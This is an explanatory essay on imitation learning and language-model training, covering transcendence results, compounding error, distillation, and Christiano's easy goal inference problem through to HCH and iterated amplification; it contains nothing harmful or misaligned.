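# Imitating human text, outperforming humans, and the easy goal inference problem

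## Learning from demonstrations, learning from reward, and what it means to outperform humans

Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment (the study of how to make AI systems pursue the aims people intend), posed the easy goal inference problem. The problem is to work out, at least roughly, what a person wants, given unlimited computing power and complete knowledge of what that person would do in every possible situation. It is "easy" because these assumptions remove two usual obstacles, scarce data and slow computers. Another obstacle remains because people make mistakes, and a record of their behaviour doesn't show which actions were mistakes.

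The problem is relevant to the many AI systems that learn by copying people, including the language models behind chatbots. Such a system gets its best training score when it matches those people, including their errors. Making it do better than them requires adding something that separates their errors from the rest of their behaviour, which depends on an assumption about what counts as a mistake.

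### Policies, rewards and demonstrations

A policy is a rule that gives the probability π(a | s) that an agent takes action a in situation s, for every situation it can face. A chess player's policy, for example, covers every position on the board. A reward function assigns a numerical score to actions or outcomes, such as one point for a won game. The expected reward of a policy is the average total score an agent collects by following it.

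In imitation learning, a system observes demonstrators' actions and adjusts its policy to match theirs, without ever seeing a reward. The simplest method, behaviour cloning, treats this as a prediction task. The system assigns a probability to each action in a given situation, and training raises the probability of the action the demonstrator took. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, measure success by the gap between the demonstrator's expected reward and the learner's, on a reward function the learner does not know. They call the demonstrator an "expert" but do not assume that the expert performs well, so a learner can succeed by this measure by matching the expected reward of a poor demonstrator.

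### Next-word prediction as imitation

Given a stretch of text, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one ("learning" may split into "learn" and "-ing"). Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, describe this in the terms above. The situation is the text so far, the action is the next token, and taking the action adds that token to the text to form the next situation. A language model is therefore a policy, and next-token prediction is a special case of behaviour cloning with writers as the demonstrators. Andreas (2022) stresses in *Language Models as Agent Models* that many people wrote the training documents, each with their own beliefs and goals, and that the model has access only to the text.

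Training minimises a quantity called the cross-entropy loss. For a document made of the tokens x₁, x₂, …, xₘ, Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, give it as

loss = − Σⱼ log π(xⱼ | x₁, …, xⱼ₋₁)

where the sum runs over all m tokens. Training then averages over all the documents. In words: at each point in the text, take the probability that the model gave to the token that came next, take its logarithm, flip the sign, and add up the results. A token that the model was certain of costs nothing. With natural logarithms, a token at 50% costs 0.69 and a token at 1% costs 4.6.

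This loss is lowest when a model reproduces the distribution of human answers, including the errors. Suppose 70% of writers who begin "17 × 24 =" finish with 408, which is correct, and 30% finish with 398. If a model gives probability q to 408 and the remainder to 398, its average loss is −0.7 log q − 0.3 log(1 − q). The loss is lowest at q = 0.7, where it is 0.61. A model that puts 99% on the correct answer has a loss of 1.39. In general, the average loss equals the entropy of the writers' distribution, which no model can reduce, plus the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's distribution is from the writers' and is zero only when the two match.

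### Learning from reward, and inferring it

Reinforcement learning starts from a reward function and needs no demonstrations. The system tries actions and receives scores, and training makes the high-scoring actions more probable. The target is the largest expected reward, so nothing in the objective refers to a person, and a score can place an action above anything a demonstrator ever did. The system does have to try that action first, a limit on which *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to training language models, insists. The mathematics bears this out for a common variant in which designers start from an existing policy π₀ and penalise departures from it. According to Zeng and colleagues, the best policy then has the form

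π(a | s) ∝ π₀(a | s) · exp(r(s, a) / β)

where r is the reward and β sets the strength of the penalty. The formula multiplies each action's old probability by a factor that grows with its reward. An action with zero probability under π₀ stays at zero, whatever its reward.

Inverse reinforcement learning instead starts from behaviour and searches for the reward function that best explains it. Zeng and colleagues assume that the person chooses according to the same formula, then find the r that makes the observed choices most probable. If π₀ gives every option equal weight, the formula describes someone who tends to pick better options but makes random mistakes. If a person's mistakes follow some other pattern, the method will infer a wrong reward. Even when the assumption holds, the data don't fully determine the reward, because adding the same constant to the reward of every action in a situation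 changes none of the choice probabilities.

### How developers train current language models

Developers combine these methods in stages. In the first and largest stage, pre-training, the model learns to predict text. *K2-Horizon* (K2 Team, 2026), which documents six open models, reports that the largest was pre-trained on 15.1 trillion tokens. The team also reports using automated pipelines to produce roughly 10 trillion tokens of synthetic pre-training text, so people are no longer the only demonstrators. Pre-training produces a base model, which can continue a text but has not been further trained to follow requests.

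Supervised fine-tuning usually comes next. The developers collect requests paired with good responses, and the model learns to predict the responses. The loss function is the same as in pre-training, as *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide for researchers, points out, and only the demonstrators change. Tom Cunningham (2023), in *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans*, counts this stage as imitation too. He sees a possible drawback, because the model now copies paid raters, who may know less about an obscure subject than the specialists whose text it read earlier. But *Beyond Imitation* (2025) shows that, under standard assumptions, fine-tuning on expert text is equivalent to learning a token-by-token reward that rationalises the text. That makes it a form of inverse reinforcement learning, though the reward still comes entirely from what the experts wrote.

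Reinforcement learning follows, with two main sources of reward, one of which is human judgment. People compare two responses to the same request, and the developers use these comparisons to fit a reward model, a second network that scores responses. In the standard version, the probability that a person prefers response A to response B is 1 / (1 + e^(−d)), where d is A's score minus B's. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a two-point lead for A gives about 88%. The developers then train the language model to produce responses with high scores. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) classes reward modeling as inverse reinforcement learning because it recovers a reward from observed human choices.

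The other source is an automatic check, such as a proof checker, a suite of software tests or a comparison with a known answer. A score from such a check is usually called a verifiable reward. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a language model whose reinforcement learning used only verifiable rewards. It explains that every prompt in the training set had an unambiguous programmatic check, and that a learned reward model would have added noise.

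The sequence varies somewhat between developers. Interconnects' *Olmo 3*, a newsletter post by makers of the open Olmo 3 models, lists fine-tuning, then direct training on preference pairs without a separate reward model, then reinforcement learning on verifiable rewards. The K2 team trained its largest model by reinforcement learning in five separate domains, merged the five resulting models into one, and then ran a final round of fine-tuning on demonstrations. Anthropic gives less detail in its system card for Claude Mythos 5, but it also does post-training and fine-tuning after pre-training, and crowd workers supply preference selections.

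### Four meanings of "outperforms humans"

A claim that a model outperforms humans leaves open which humans, and how to combine their results. Cunningham separates four standards. Take questions with numerical answers, and write a for the correct answer to a question, âᵢ for the answer of person i out of m people, and ā for the model's answer. E[…] stands for the average over questions. The model's error is E[(a − ā)²], and each standard sets a different ceiling for it:

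- **Weak:** the average person's error, (1/m) Σᵢ E[(a − âᵢ)²].
- **Medium:** the error of the averaged answer, E[(a − (1/m) Σᵢ âᵢ)²].
- **Strong:** the error of the best single person, minᵢ E[(a − âᵢ)²].
- **Super-strong:** the error left after picking the best person afresh on each question, E[minᵢ (a − âᵢ)²].

Cunningham's printed formula for the super-strong standard takes the minimum before squaring. This is evidently a mistake, because the minimum of the signed errors would be the largest overestimate.

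Suppose three people and a model guess how many beans are in each of three jars.

| | Jar 1 | Jar 2 | Jar 3 | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True count | 20 | 40 | 60 | |
| Ana | 23 | 40 | 57 | 6 |
| Ben | 20 | 46 | 66 | 24 |
| Cy | 26 | 43 | 66 | 27 |
| Average of the three guesses | 23 | 43 | 63 | 9 |
| Closest guess on each jar | 20 | 40 | 57 | 3 |
| Model | 21 | 42 | 64 | 7 |

The three people's errors average 19, so the model, with an error of 7, easily meets the weak standard. It also meets the medium standard, since the averaged guess has an error of 9. It fails the strong standard because Ana's error is 6, and it fails the super-strong standard, which here requires an error of 3 or less.

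Now suppose Cy misses by the same amounts in the opposite direction, guessing 14, 37 and 54. Each person is as accurate as before, so the weak, strong and super-strong ceilings stay at 19, 6 and 3. But the averaged guesses become 19, 41 and 59, with an error of only 1. The model's guesses have not changed, but it now meets only the weak standard. Cunningham notes that the medium and strong standards have no fixed order, and in this second case the averaged guesses have a smaller error than even the closest individual guesses for each jar. The averaged answer is never worse than the average person, but how much better it is depends on whether people's mistakes cancel. A system that gave the averaged guess would fail the strong standard in the first case and meet all four in the second.

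Cunningham thinks imitation can easily meet the weak, medium and strong standards by reducing noise and combining expertise, and that the interesting question is whether it can meet the super-strong one.

All four standards assume a correct answer that does not depend on the people being compared, such as the number of beans in a jar. An ordinary sentence arguably has no such answer, because it means roughly what readers take it to mean, and Cunningham finds it hard to see how a model could be super-strong at reading comprehension. Image recognition falls in between. A photograph either shows a dog or does not, but most test sets treat human labels as the truth, so a model loses marks when it rightly disagrees with the labellers. Cunningham's remedy is to take new photographs of real dogs, or to blur existing photographs, so that the tester knows the answer without asking anyone what the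 picture shows.

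## The argument that perfect imitation stops at human performance

A system that learns only by imitation, and imitates perfectly, scores exactly what its demonstrators score on average. The argument for this has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Training rewards the system only for being close to human behaviour.
2. At the lowest possible training loss, the system produces each output with the same probability as its demonstrators do.
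3. Expected reward is an average over outputs, with each output's reward weighted by its probability.
4. So the system's expected reward equals its demonstrators' average expected reward.

The cross-entropy loss supports the first two premises, and the third is the definition of expected reward. In the earlier example of "17 × 24 =", 70% of the writers gave the right answer, and the model with the lowest loss also gives it 70% of the time. If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong answer earns 0, the writers and the model both average 0.7.

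The argument holds for any reward that depends only on the output. On average, the model will be as accurate, funny or persuasive as the writers it imitates. It may still be much faster or cheaper than they are, so the argument doesn't cover measures such as correct answers per hour.

No real model fits its data perfectly, but a close fit is enough for an approximate version of the argument. Rohatgi and colleagues use an inequality that holds for any reward between 0 and 1:

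learner's expected reward ≥ demonstrator's expected reward − D

Here D is the Hellinger distance between the learner's and the demonstrator's distributions over whole outputs, which is zero when the two are identical. The inequality also holds with the learner and the demonstrator swapped, so D limits how far the learner's score can be above or below the demonstrator's. If D is 0.05, the two scores differ by at most 0.05.

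### Several demonstrators

*Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) proves that, under certain conditions, a model cannot score higher than every one of its human demonstrators through imitation alone, even if they have different strengths. The paper calls outscoring every demonstrator "transcendence".

In their setting, k demonstrators respond to inputs x, such as exam questions or chess positions. Demonstrator i gives output y with probability fᵢ(y | x). For each input in the training data, one demonstrator supplies the output, and all k have the same chance of being the one. The training data therefore follow the mixture

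f̄(y | x) = (1/k) Σᵢ fᵢ(y | x)

Given unlimited data and the freedom to fit any function, the model with the lowest cross-entropy loss is f̄ itself. Write R(f) for the expected reward of f on the test inputs. Expected reward is linear, which means that the reward of a mixture is the same mixture of the separate rewards. Hence

R(f̄) = (1/k) Σᵢ R(fᵢ) ≤ maxᵢ R(fᵢ)

The last step is Proposition 1 of the paper, and its entire proof is that an average cannot exceed its largest member.

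Suppose three demonstrators answer exam questions and score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3. A model that imitates all three behaves as if it picked one of them at random for each question and gave that person's answer, so it scores (0.9 + 0.6 + 0.3) / 3 = 0.6. Adding a fourth demonstrator who scores 0.2 lowers the model's score to 0.5, even though the training data still includes the best demonstrator's answers. The model matches its best demonstrator only if all of them are equally good.

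Picking an answer at random is different from averaging the answers. In the earlier example of beans in a jar, a model that imitated Ana, Ben and Cy would give one of their guesses at random. Its mean squared error would be 19, the same as the average person's, so it would only just reach Cunningham's weak standard. Averaging the guesses gives an error of 9, but a model that did this would no longer be imitating anyone. For the third jar it would answer 63, which none of the three guessed.

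### What the proof assumes

The proof relies on five conditions, and real systems break all of them to some degree.

- The model draws its outputs with the probabilities it learned. If it always gives its most probable answer instead, it can beat every demonstrator, provided that right answers are more common than any particular mistake.
- Every demonstrator is equally likely to respond to every input. If people write mostly about what they know, the model can score higher than any of them.
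- The training inputs cover the test inputs. On a question unlike any in the training data, the loss does not determine the model's answer, which may be better or worse than a person's.
- The fit is perfect. An imperfect model usually scores lower than its demonstrators, though it can gain if the behaviour it fails to reproduce consists of their mistakes.
- Nothing else shapes the model. A reward or a filter that favours correct answers changes the target, and the human average is then no longer a ceiling.

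Ordinary text plainly violates the condition that demonstrators are equally likely on every input. Suppose a doctor scores 0.9 on medical questions and 0.3 on legal ones, a lawyer scores the reverse, and a test contains equal numbers of both. Each person averages 0.6, and so does an equal mixture of the two. But if the doctor writes 80% of the medical answers in the training data and the lawyer writes 80% of the legal ones, the model scores 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.78, with no change to how it draws its answers. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (2025) calls this "skill selection" and assumes that experts tend to produce data within their expertise. The gain therefore depends on people making fewer mistakes on the subjects they choose to write about, and the same mechanism lowers the score where the most confident writers on a subject know the least.

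Zhang and colleagues recognise that unequal weighting could allow transcendence, but they leave the analysis to later work. They avoid the proposition's limit by changing how the model samples its outputs, as described in "How a model trained on many people can beat each of them".

### Why imitators often fall short of their demonstrators

In practice, many imitators do worse than the people they copy, especially on long tasks. A car that learns from careful drivers may drift slightly towards the edge of the road. Careful drivers are rarely in that position, so few demonstrations show how to steer back, and the car drifts further.

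Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the resulting loss can grow with the square of the task's length. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, restate the result as

J(π) ≤ J(π*) + T²ε

where T is the number of steps, π is the learner's policy and π* is the demonstrator's. J is the total cost of following a policy, with a cost of at most 1 per step. The error rate ε is the probability that the learner's action differs from the demonstrator's, measured only in situations that the demonstrator reaches.

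The square comes from multiplying two bounds. Over T steps, the probability that the learner ever departs from the demonstrator is at most Tε. After a departure, the learner may be in situations it never saw in training, and in the worst case it incurs the maximum loss on every remaining step, up to T in total. The product is T²ε.

Some tasks do show this growth. Ross and colleagues cite an example by Kääriäinen in which a learner predicts a sequence one item at a time. During training, it always receives the correct previous item and errs with probability ε. When it runs alone, it receives its own previous prediction, so an error persists until another error cancels it. With ε = 1% and T = 100, the formula they give yields about 29 expected mistakes, compared with 1 if the learner always received the correct previous item.

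Their remedy, DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation"), collects demonstrations in the situations the learner reaches. Over several rounds, the learner acts, the demonstrator labels each situation it reached with the action they would take there, and the learner trains on all the data so far. If ε now measures the error rate in the learner's own situations, the extra cost is at most uTε, where u is the most that a single wrong action can add to the total cost if the demonstrator takes over afterwards. If the demonstrator could recover within a few steps, u is small and the extra cost grows only in proportion to T, but if a mistake can't be repaired, u can be as large as T and the bound is no better than before. Because the labels come from the demonstrator, DAgger helps the learner match the demonstrator's performance but doesn't train it to exceed that performance.

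Foster and colleagues revised the classical picture in 2024. They showed that behaviour cloning with the logarithmic loss, the loss used for language models, need not suffer from compounding error at all. As Rohatgi and colleagues restate the result, with probability at least 1 − δ,

D² ≤ 2 log(|Π| / δ) / n

where D is again the Hellinger distance, n is the number of demonstrations, and |Π| is the number of policies the learner can choose from. The length of the task does not appear. With a million candidate policies, 10,000 demonstrations and δ = 1%, D is at most about 0.06. The learner's expected reward is then within 0.06 of the demonstrator's, whether a demonstration has ten steps or ten thousand.

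The two results differ partly because they start from different information. The classical theorem uses only the average error per step and assumes the worst about what follows each error. The logarithmic loss of a whole demonstration is the sum of the losses of its steps, so minimising it fits the distribution of whole demonstrations directly. The results also differ because the 2024 result assumes that the reward for the entire task lies between 0 and 1. If each step can earn up to 1, the possible gap becomes T × D, which grows with length but not with its square.

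The new result also requires that one of the candidate policies matches the demonstrator's exactly. Rohatgi and colleagues show that without this condition, the error can again grow with length. Even if some available policy has a squared distance of only ε² from the demonstrator, next-token prediction can produce one whose squared distance grows roughly as ε²T, until its distribution has little in common with the demonstrator's. A different fitting method could in principle avoid this growth, but they prove that any objective that sums a separate loss for each token has the same worst case. The condition probably fails for language models, since a finite network cannot exactly represent the distribution of all text on the internet.

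The same concern arises in distillation, where one language model (the student) learns from text that another (the teacher) generated. *Backtracking When It Strays* (2026) derives a worst-case rate of L²ε for the total variation distance between the student's texts and the teacher's, where L is the number of tokens. This overstates the growth, because the student's errors along the teacher's own texts add up to at most Lε, and that sum bounds the distance. The quadratic rate applies to the number of mistakes, as in the classical theorem, where one mistake can cause mistakes at every later step.

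Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) provide direct evidence on language models in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. They gave models a dictionary that assigned a number to each word, then supplied one word per turn and asked for the running total. A model with a constant accuracy of 99% per step would have an even chance of completing 69 steps without a mistake. Qwen3-32B, the best model in this test, was almost perfect on the first turn, but its chance of a flawless run fell below 50% within 15 turns.

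The model's accuracy per turn fell as the task went on. To find out why, the researchers replaced the models' earlier answers with histories containing a chosen share of wrong totals. Accuracy at turn 100 dropped as that share rose, even in models with more than 200 billion parameters. Sinha and colleagues suggest that training models to predict likely continuations causes this. If so, the extra errors result from accurate imitation, because a document full of wrong totals probably continues with more of them.

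Qwen3 models trained through reinforcement learning to reason before answering did not show the effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong. That fits the idea that rewarding correct answers reduces the influence of the preceding text. But these models also work out each turn without referring to their earlier answers, and removing the history helped the other models too. The experiment therefore does not establish how much of the difference is due to the reward.

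### Imitating a stronger model

In 2023 many developers hoped to match ChatGPT cheaply by training smaller open models on its outputs. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2024) tested this approach in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary Language Models*. They fine-tuned models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT's responses, mostly from conversations users had posted online. About 70 crowd workers then compared the models' responses with ChatGPT's on 255 prompts, without knowing which system wrote which. The workers rated roughly 70% of the best imitator's responses as equal to ChatGPT's or better.

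On benchmarks with fixed answers, however, more imitation data improved scores little and sometimes lowered them. These benchmarks covered general knowledge, factual questions, programming and school mathematics. The imitators had learned ChatGPT's confident, well-organised style but not its accuracy. When asked how one reinforcement learning algorithm improves on another, an imitator gave an overview, a list of differences and a summary, as ChatGPT did, but the content was wrong. Crowd workers without expertise in a subject could easily miss such errors, so their ratings partly measured style.

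The shortfall depended heavily on what the data covered. Training on 100,000 responses to varied requests did not improve accuracy on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions. Gudibande and colleagues also generated about 6,000 ChatGPT answers to questions of that kind, and training only on those raised accuracy sharply. Starting from a larger base model helped more than adding imitation data. These students performed far below their teacher, so the study is evidence about how hard it is to reach the teacher's level but doesn't test whether imitation stops there.

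Later results show that imitation can transfer considerable skill when the training text includes the teacher's reasoning. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* reports training an 8-billion-parameter base model on a stronger model's worked solutions to 400,000 prompts. The student scored 60% on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition. The post also cites a score of 86% for another 8-billion-parameter model, distilled from a version of DeepSeek-R1. The competition problems have definite answers, so copying a confident style would not produce such scores. The results are compatible with the earlier finding that imitation helps most on tasks the data cover well.

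However, they do not make distillation reliable. Kajitsuka, Honda and Takase (2026), in *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective*, compared students' scores before and after distillation, a check that earlier studies had omitted. They trained models of 0.5 to 32 billion parameters on teachers' solutions to mathematics problems and tested them on five mathematics benchmarks. The students got worse in most configurations. They had already been through instruction tuning and were good at mathematics, so training on the teachers' solutions may have displaced something better that they had already learned, but the researchers do not establish the cause.

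The team then chose 15 reasoning tasks on which the teachers led the students by more than 30 percentage points on average. Distillation usually helped on these tasks, though four or five of them, depending on the teachers, showed little gain or a loss. Stronger teachers helped mainly by supplying more correct examples, rather than better reasoning to learn from.

Kajitsuka and colleagues kept only the solutions whose final answer matched an answer key, so a student trained on them imitates only the teacher's successes. If the teacher solves a problem in 60% of its attempts, a perfect imitator of the filtered solutions would get that problem right every time. The proof's ceiling no longer applies, because the answer key adds the missing information about which outputs are mistakes.

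Distillation can also use the idea behind DAgger. According to *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026), training on fixed teacher text leaves the student unprepared for its own errors. In on-policy distillation, the student instead writes its own solutions and receives a score for each token based on the teacher's probabilities. Thinking Machines Lab cites the Qwen3 developers' figures for a student that scored 55.0% on AIME 2024 after training on fixed text. From that starting point, reinforcement learning reached 67.6% in 17,920 GPU hours, while on-policy distillation reached 74.4% in 1,800. In the lab's own experiment, on-policy distillation raised the student's score from 60% to 70%.

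The method scores each token by comparing the student's log-probability for it with the teacher's. The average penalty is zero when the two distributions match and positive otherwise. The student therefore incurs a penalty for departing from the teacher, whether its answers become better or worse.

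## The easy goal inference problem

A system might get past this limit by working out a person's goals from their behaviour, instead of copying the behaviour, and then pursuing those goals more skilfully than the person can. Christiano thought this approach to AI safety was particularly promising, partly because researchers could start building such systems immediately. He also thought it relied on the optimistic assumption that a person is an imperfect rational agent, with real values that an observer can extract from imperfect behaviour.

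Christiano posed the easy goal inference problem to isolate that assumption. It appears in *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*, a 2015 post on his AI control blog. Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, republished the post in early November 2018 as part of the Value Learning sequence on the AI Alignment Forum.

### What the problem grants

In Christiano's statement of the problem, the solver has unlimited computing power and a person's complete policy, which is a lookup table of what the person would do after every possible sequence of observations. The solver must find "any reasonable representation of any reasonable approximation to what that human wants".

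These terms are very generous. No one could collect such a table, because a person who received a single yes-or-no observation each second could have 2³⁰⁰ different histories after five minutes, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. The table also covers situations that will never occur. Shah (2018), in *What is ambitious value learning?*, imagines putting a person in a simulated world of any complexity, with false memories of the life that led there, and recording what the person does. The solver can look up the result of any such experiment. With unlimited computation, it can also compare every possible explanation of the table.

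The standard for success is low too. The answer doesn't have to be a reward function; a ranked list of priorities might do. It can be wrong in places as long as it is reasonable overall. The problem also concerns only one person, so the solver doesn't have to reconcile people who disagree.

Christiano nevertheless considered the problem wide open, and he expected it to stay very tough even when the person whose goals are being inferred makes fairly simple decisions in a toy universe. The table does not show which of its entries are mistakes, and more computation cannot add that information. This gap mattered to him because he expected ordinary progress in AI to produce good predictions of human behaviour and systems that match experts. The easy problem assumes both, so alignment also requires solving whatever difficulty remains.

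Wei Dai, commenting on Shah's post, pointed out that a person with a different past may have different values, so the table's entries for a childhood in a monastery and a childhood in a casino may in effect describe two people. Shah suggested using only the entries that continue from the person's present memories. This restricts the table to one person's possible futures, but Shah accepted that those futures might still lead to different values.

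### Why a more accurate model only copies better

A model that correctly predicted every entry in the table would be a perfect imitator, so the limit on imitation would apply to it. Christiano writes that perfect accuracy leads "exactly to human mimicry and no farther".

To do better than the person, the solver must separate what the person is trying to achieve from the ways they fall short. An account of these shortfalls is called an error model. The system can then keep the goal, discard the errors, and look for better ways to reach the goal. Any improvement over the person comes from this separation, because the rest of the model only describes what the person already does. The error model also determines what the system preserves, because the system treats any behaviour not classed as an error as evidence of what the person wants.

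The solver therefore needs a way to tell a good error model from a bad one. Machine learning researchers normally compare models by how well they predict the data, but an error model predicts behaviour only when combined with a goal. A wrong error model combined with a suitably wrong goal can predict the person's behaviour perfectly.

Suppose a chess beginner keeps losing her knights to forks, moves in which one piece attacks two enemy pieces at once so that the opponent can usually save only one. She often has a choice between a safe square for her knight and one that allows a fork, and she picks the dangerous square 80% of the time. One explanation is that she wants to win and overlooks forks. Another is that she likes giving up knights this way and occasionally moves to the safe square by accident.

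The table below compares these explanations with a third, that she wants to win and almost always sees forks. The loss is the cross-entropy loss from earlier, averaged over her choices.

| Explanation | Predicted chance of the dangerous square | Average loss | Best move for a system helping her |
|---|---|---|---|
| She wants to win and overlooks forks | 80% | 0.50 | Safe square |
| She likes giving up knights to forks | 80% | 0.50 | Dangerous square |
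| She wants to win and sees forks | 1% | 3.69 | Safe square |

The loss rules out the explanation that she sees forks and wants to win. It cannot separate the other two, which make the same predictions but call for opposite moves. Her mistakes are the 80% of moves that allow a fork if she wants to win, but the other 20% if she likes giving up knights.

A wrong choice here is worse than imitation. An imitator would keep her knight safe 20% of the time, as she does, but a system that inferred she enjoyed losing knights would never keep it safe.

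More observations would not settle whether she loses knights by mistake or on purpose. If someone offered her an easy way to give up a knight without a fork, she would probably refuse. That counts against a general taste for losing knights, but not against a taste for losing them to forks. She may also groan when the fork appears and say that she missed it, but this fits the rival explanation too if she enjoys complaining about her losses. That explanation becomes absurd, but it still predicts every entry in the table. To reject it, the solver needs some assumption about what people are likely to want or how they are likely to go wrong. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that any goal is compatible with a person's behaviour under some account of how that person plans.

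Christiano doubted that researchers could simply write down the right error model. Existing models were very simple, and many were just a rational agent with random noise added. He thought that fully describing how people depart from the rational pursuit of their goals would probably be no easier than fully describing human behaviour. Simple error models do work in some narrow domains, where people behave almost rationally.

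Anyone trying to solve the problem could in principle practise on agents whose goals are already known. Christiano, in *AI alignment topics*, an undated list of research directions, asks whether researchers could sample from a range of such agents that also includes people. A programmer could, for example, build thousands of artificial chess players with chosen goals and blind spots, then train a system to infer the goals from the moves. Because the programmer knows the players' goals, they could score the system on the goals it inferred as well as on its predictions. The difficulty is making the artificial players err as people do. A system trained on players who all overlook forks would learn to treat lost knights as accidents only because the programmer had assumed they were.

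### Ambiguities that are easier to resolve

Other ambiguities in interpreting behaviour are easy to confuse with this one. The simplest comes from a shortage of data. Someone who walks to the kitchen every day at noon may want lunch or may like the view from the window. If the food moves to another room, the next walk will probably show which. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a result by Amin and Singh, who showed that observing behaviour across all possible environments resolves ambiguities of this kind, provided that the behaviour is optimal. Similarly, the kitchen test gives the wrong answer if the person goes there out of habit or has not heard that the food has moved. In the easy goal inference problem, there is no shortage of data, but people can still make errors.

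Doubling every reward, like adding a constant to every reward, leaves a reward-maximising agent's choices unchanged, so this ambiguity is harmless. Armstrong and Mindermann distinguish it from the ambiguity that irrationality creates, which can lead a system to choose almost arbitrarily bad actions. In the chess example, rescaling the rewards cannot turn a preference for winning into one for losing knights.

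Another problem is ontology identification, or translating goals between different models of the world. A person may care about happiness, while an AI system describes the world in terms of particles or brain states. The system has to work out which of these states count as happiness, or what to do if the concept has no clear counterpart. Chess avoids this problem almost entirely, because the beginner and a chess program can describe the board in the same way, including what a knight is and when she has lost it. Her goal is still uncertain, so solving the translation problem would not solve the easy goal inference problem.

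### Ambitious value learning and the default outcome

Shah's sequence calls almost the same project "ambitious value learning", which means learning an explicit utility function from human behaviour for an AI system to maximise. The utility function plays the role of a reward function and can depend on the whole history of events. The project is "ambitious" because the system is supposed to exceed human performance and make the world better for people than they could make it themselves. The easy goal inference problem is ambitious value learning with infinite data and computing power, except that Christiano accepts answers that are not utility functions.

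Shah presents ambitious value learning as a way to define the behaviour that people want from an AI system, leaving aside how to compute it, so he can assume infinite data and computation. In practice, a system might act before it has learned enough, or meet situations in which the learned function no longer holds. The assumption removes these problems, but the system still needs a model of human error.

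Shah has remarked that inverse reinforcement learning reduces to imitation by default. He explains why in *Alignment Newsletter #31* (2018), where he summarises Christiano's post. If the solver assumes that people act optimally, a system that maximises the inferred utility function will reproduce human behaviour without surpassing it. Because this assumption leaves no room for mistakes, the inferred reward has to rate each of the chess beginner's usual moves at least as highly as any alternative, and a system that maximises it gains nothing by avoiding forks.

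This default is fairly mild, since the system does roughly what the person would have done. It is less mild when the solver has seen only part of the behaviour and must extend the reward to new situations. A system that has seen the beginner lose 50 knights might infer that she likes losing them in general, then find ways to lose knights that she would never have thought of.

### Asking the person after long reflection

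The lookup table includes what people would say as well as what they would do. It therefore includes what the chess beginner would say if someone showed her the forks, let her study chess for a year and then asked what she was trying to do in her early games. She would almost certainly say she was trying to win. So it may seem that the solver can skip the error model and look up her answer.

Dai proposed a two-stage version of this in his discussion with Shah. First, an AI system would learn only how people want their lives to go while they work out their values. For example, they might want a safe place to think, other people to talk to, and help with philosophical questions. Then the system would learn their full values from the lives that met these conditions.

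Shah replied that the proposal has a built-in error model, which assumes that people may be mistaken in anything they do except when they talk about how they want their lives to go. He considered this better than most error models and possibly good enough, but thought the assumption could still be false. For instance, people may say they want freedom from manipulation when they would be better off letting an AI system argue with them about their values.

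Dai agreed that he was almost certainly mistaken about how he wanted his life to go. He wanted protection from manipulation only because he did not know how to let an AI system influence his values safely. Shah accepted that the proposal would therefore not recover a person's true utility function, though it might come close enough to produce a very good future. The easy goal inference problem requires only a reasonable approximation, so this possibility is a serious point in the proposal's favour.

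How close it comes depends on whether reflection leads to a stable answer. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that people judge their own values differently depending on details as trivial as the order of the questions. Longer reflection might remove such effects, but it might also amplify them if an argument someone happens to hear early changes how they judge later ones. The table would then contain many reflective answers from the same person, some conflicting. The solver would need a rule for choosing the right conditions for reflection, and that rule would again depend on a view of which influences improve a person's judgment and which distort it.

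Reflection works well for the beginner because chess has a clear standard of success and she can come to understand her earlier mistakes. It is less certain to work for someone deciding how much comfort to give up for strangers. After a year of thought, that person may have changed their values instead of discovering what they wanted all along.

### HCH and iterated amplification

Christiano's alternative is based on reflection. In his list of research directions, he notes that he has usually thought about how an AI system should behave in terms of which processes of deliberation people endorse. On this view, the system can use its knowledge of the person to work out where a long and careful deliberation would lead, without needing to find goals hidden in the lookup table.

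Christiano described an idealised version in 2016. In it, a man called Hugh has a machine that answers every question exactly as Hugh would if he had the same machine. Hugh can therefore divide a hard question into parts and pass them to copies of himself, who can divide them again. Christiano named this process HCH, for "Humans Consulting HCH". He considered it his best precise definition of a person's enlightened judgment, but conceded that it had plenty of problems.

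Delegation lets the process use far more thought than one person could supply. If each copy works for an hour and asks other copies ten questions, an answer with four levels of delegation below Hugh draws on 11,111 hours of work, or more than five years of full-time employment. No copy has to think for longer than an hour, so a system that can imitate an hour of Hugh's thinking could in principle carry out the whole process.

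The definition needs a stopping rule. If Hugh always repeats what the machine tells him, any answer is consistent with the definition, because each copy takes its answer from the next. A time budget that shrinks at every level would solve this, since the copies at the bottom would have to answer without the machine.

Iterated amplification is a training method that aims to approximate HCH. In its imitative form, it has four steps:

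1. Train a model to imitate the answers a person gives alone.
2. Let the person answer harder questions with the help of many copies of that model.
3. Train a new model to imitate the answers of the person and the copies together.
4. Give the person copies of the new model, and repeat.

Each model still imitates its demonstrator, so the limit on perfect imitation still applies, but the demonstrator changes each round. By the third round, the model is imitating a person whose assistants learned from a person with assistants, and that team may be able to answer questions that the person could not answer alone. *Paul's research agenda FAQ*, which Christiano endorsed as a reasonable account of his views, describes the goal as arbitrarily powerful AI assistants that only try to help their operators.

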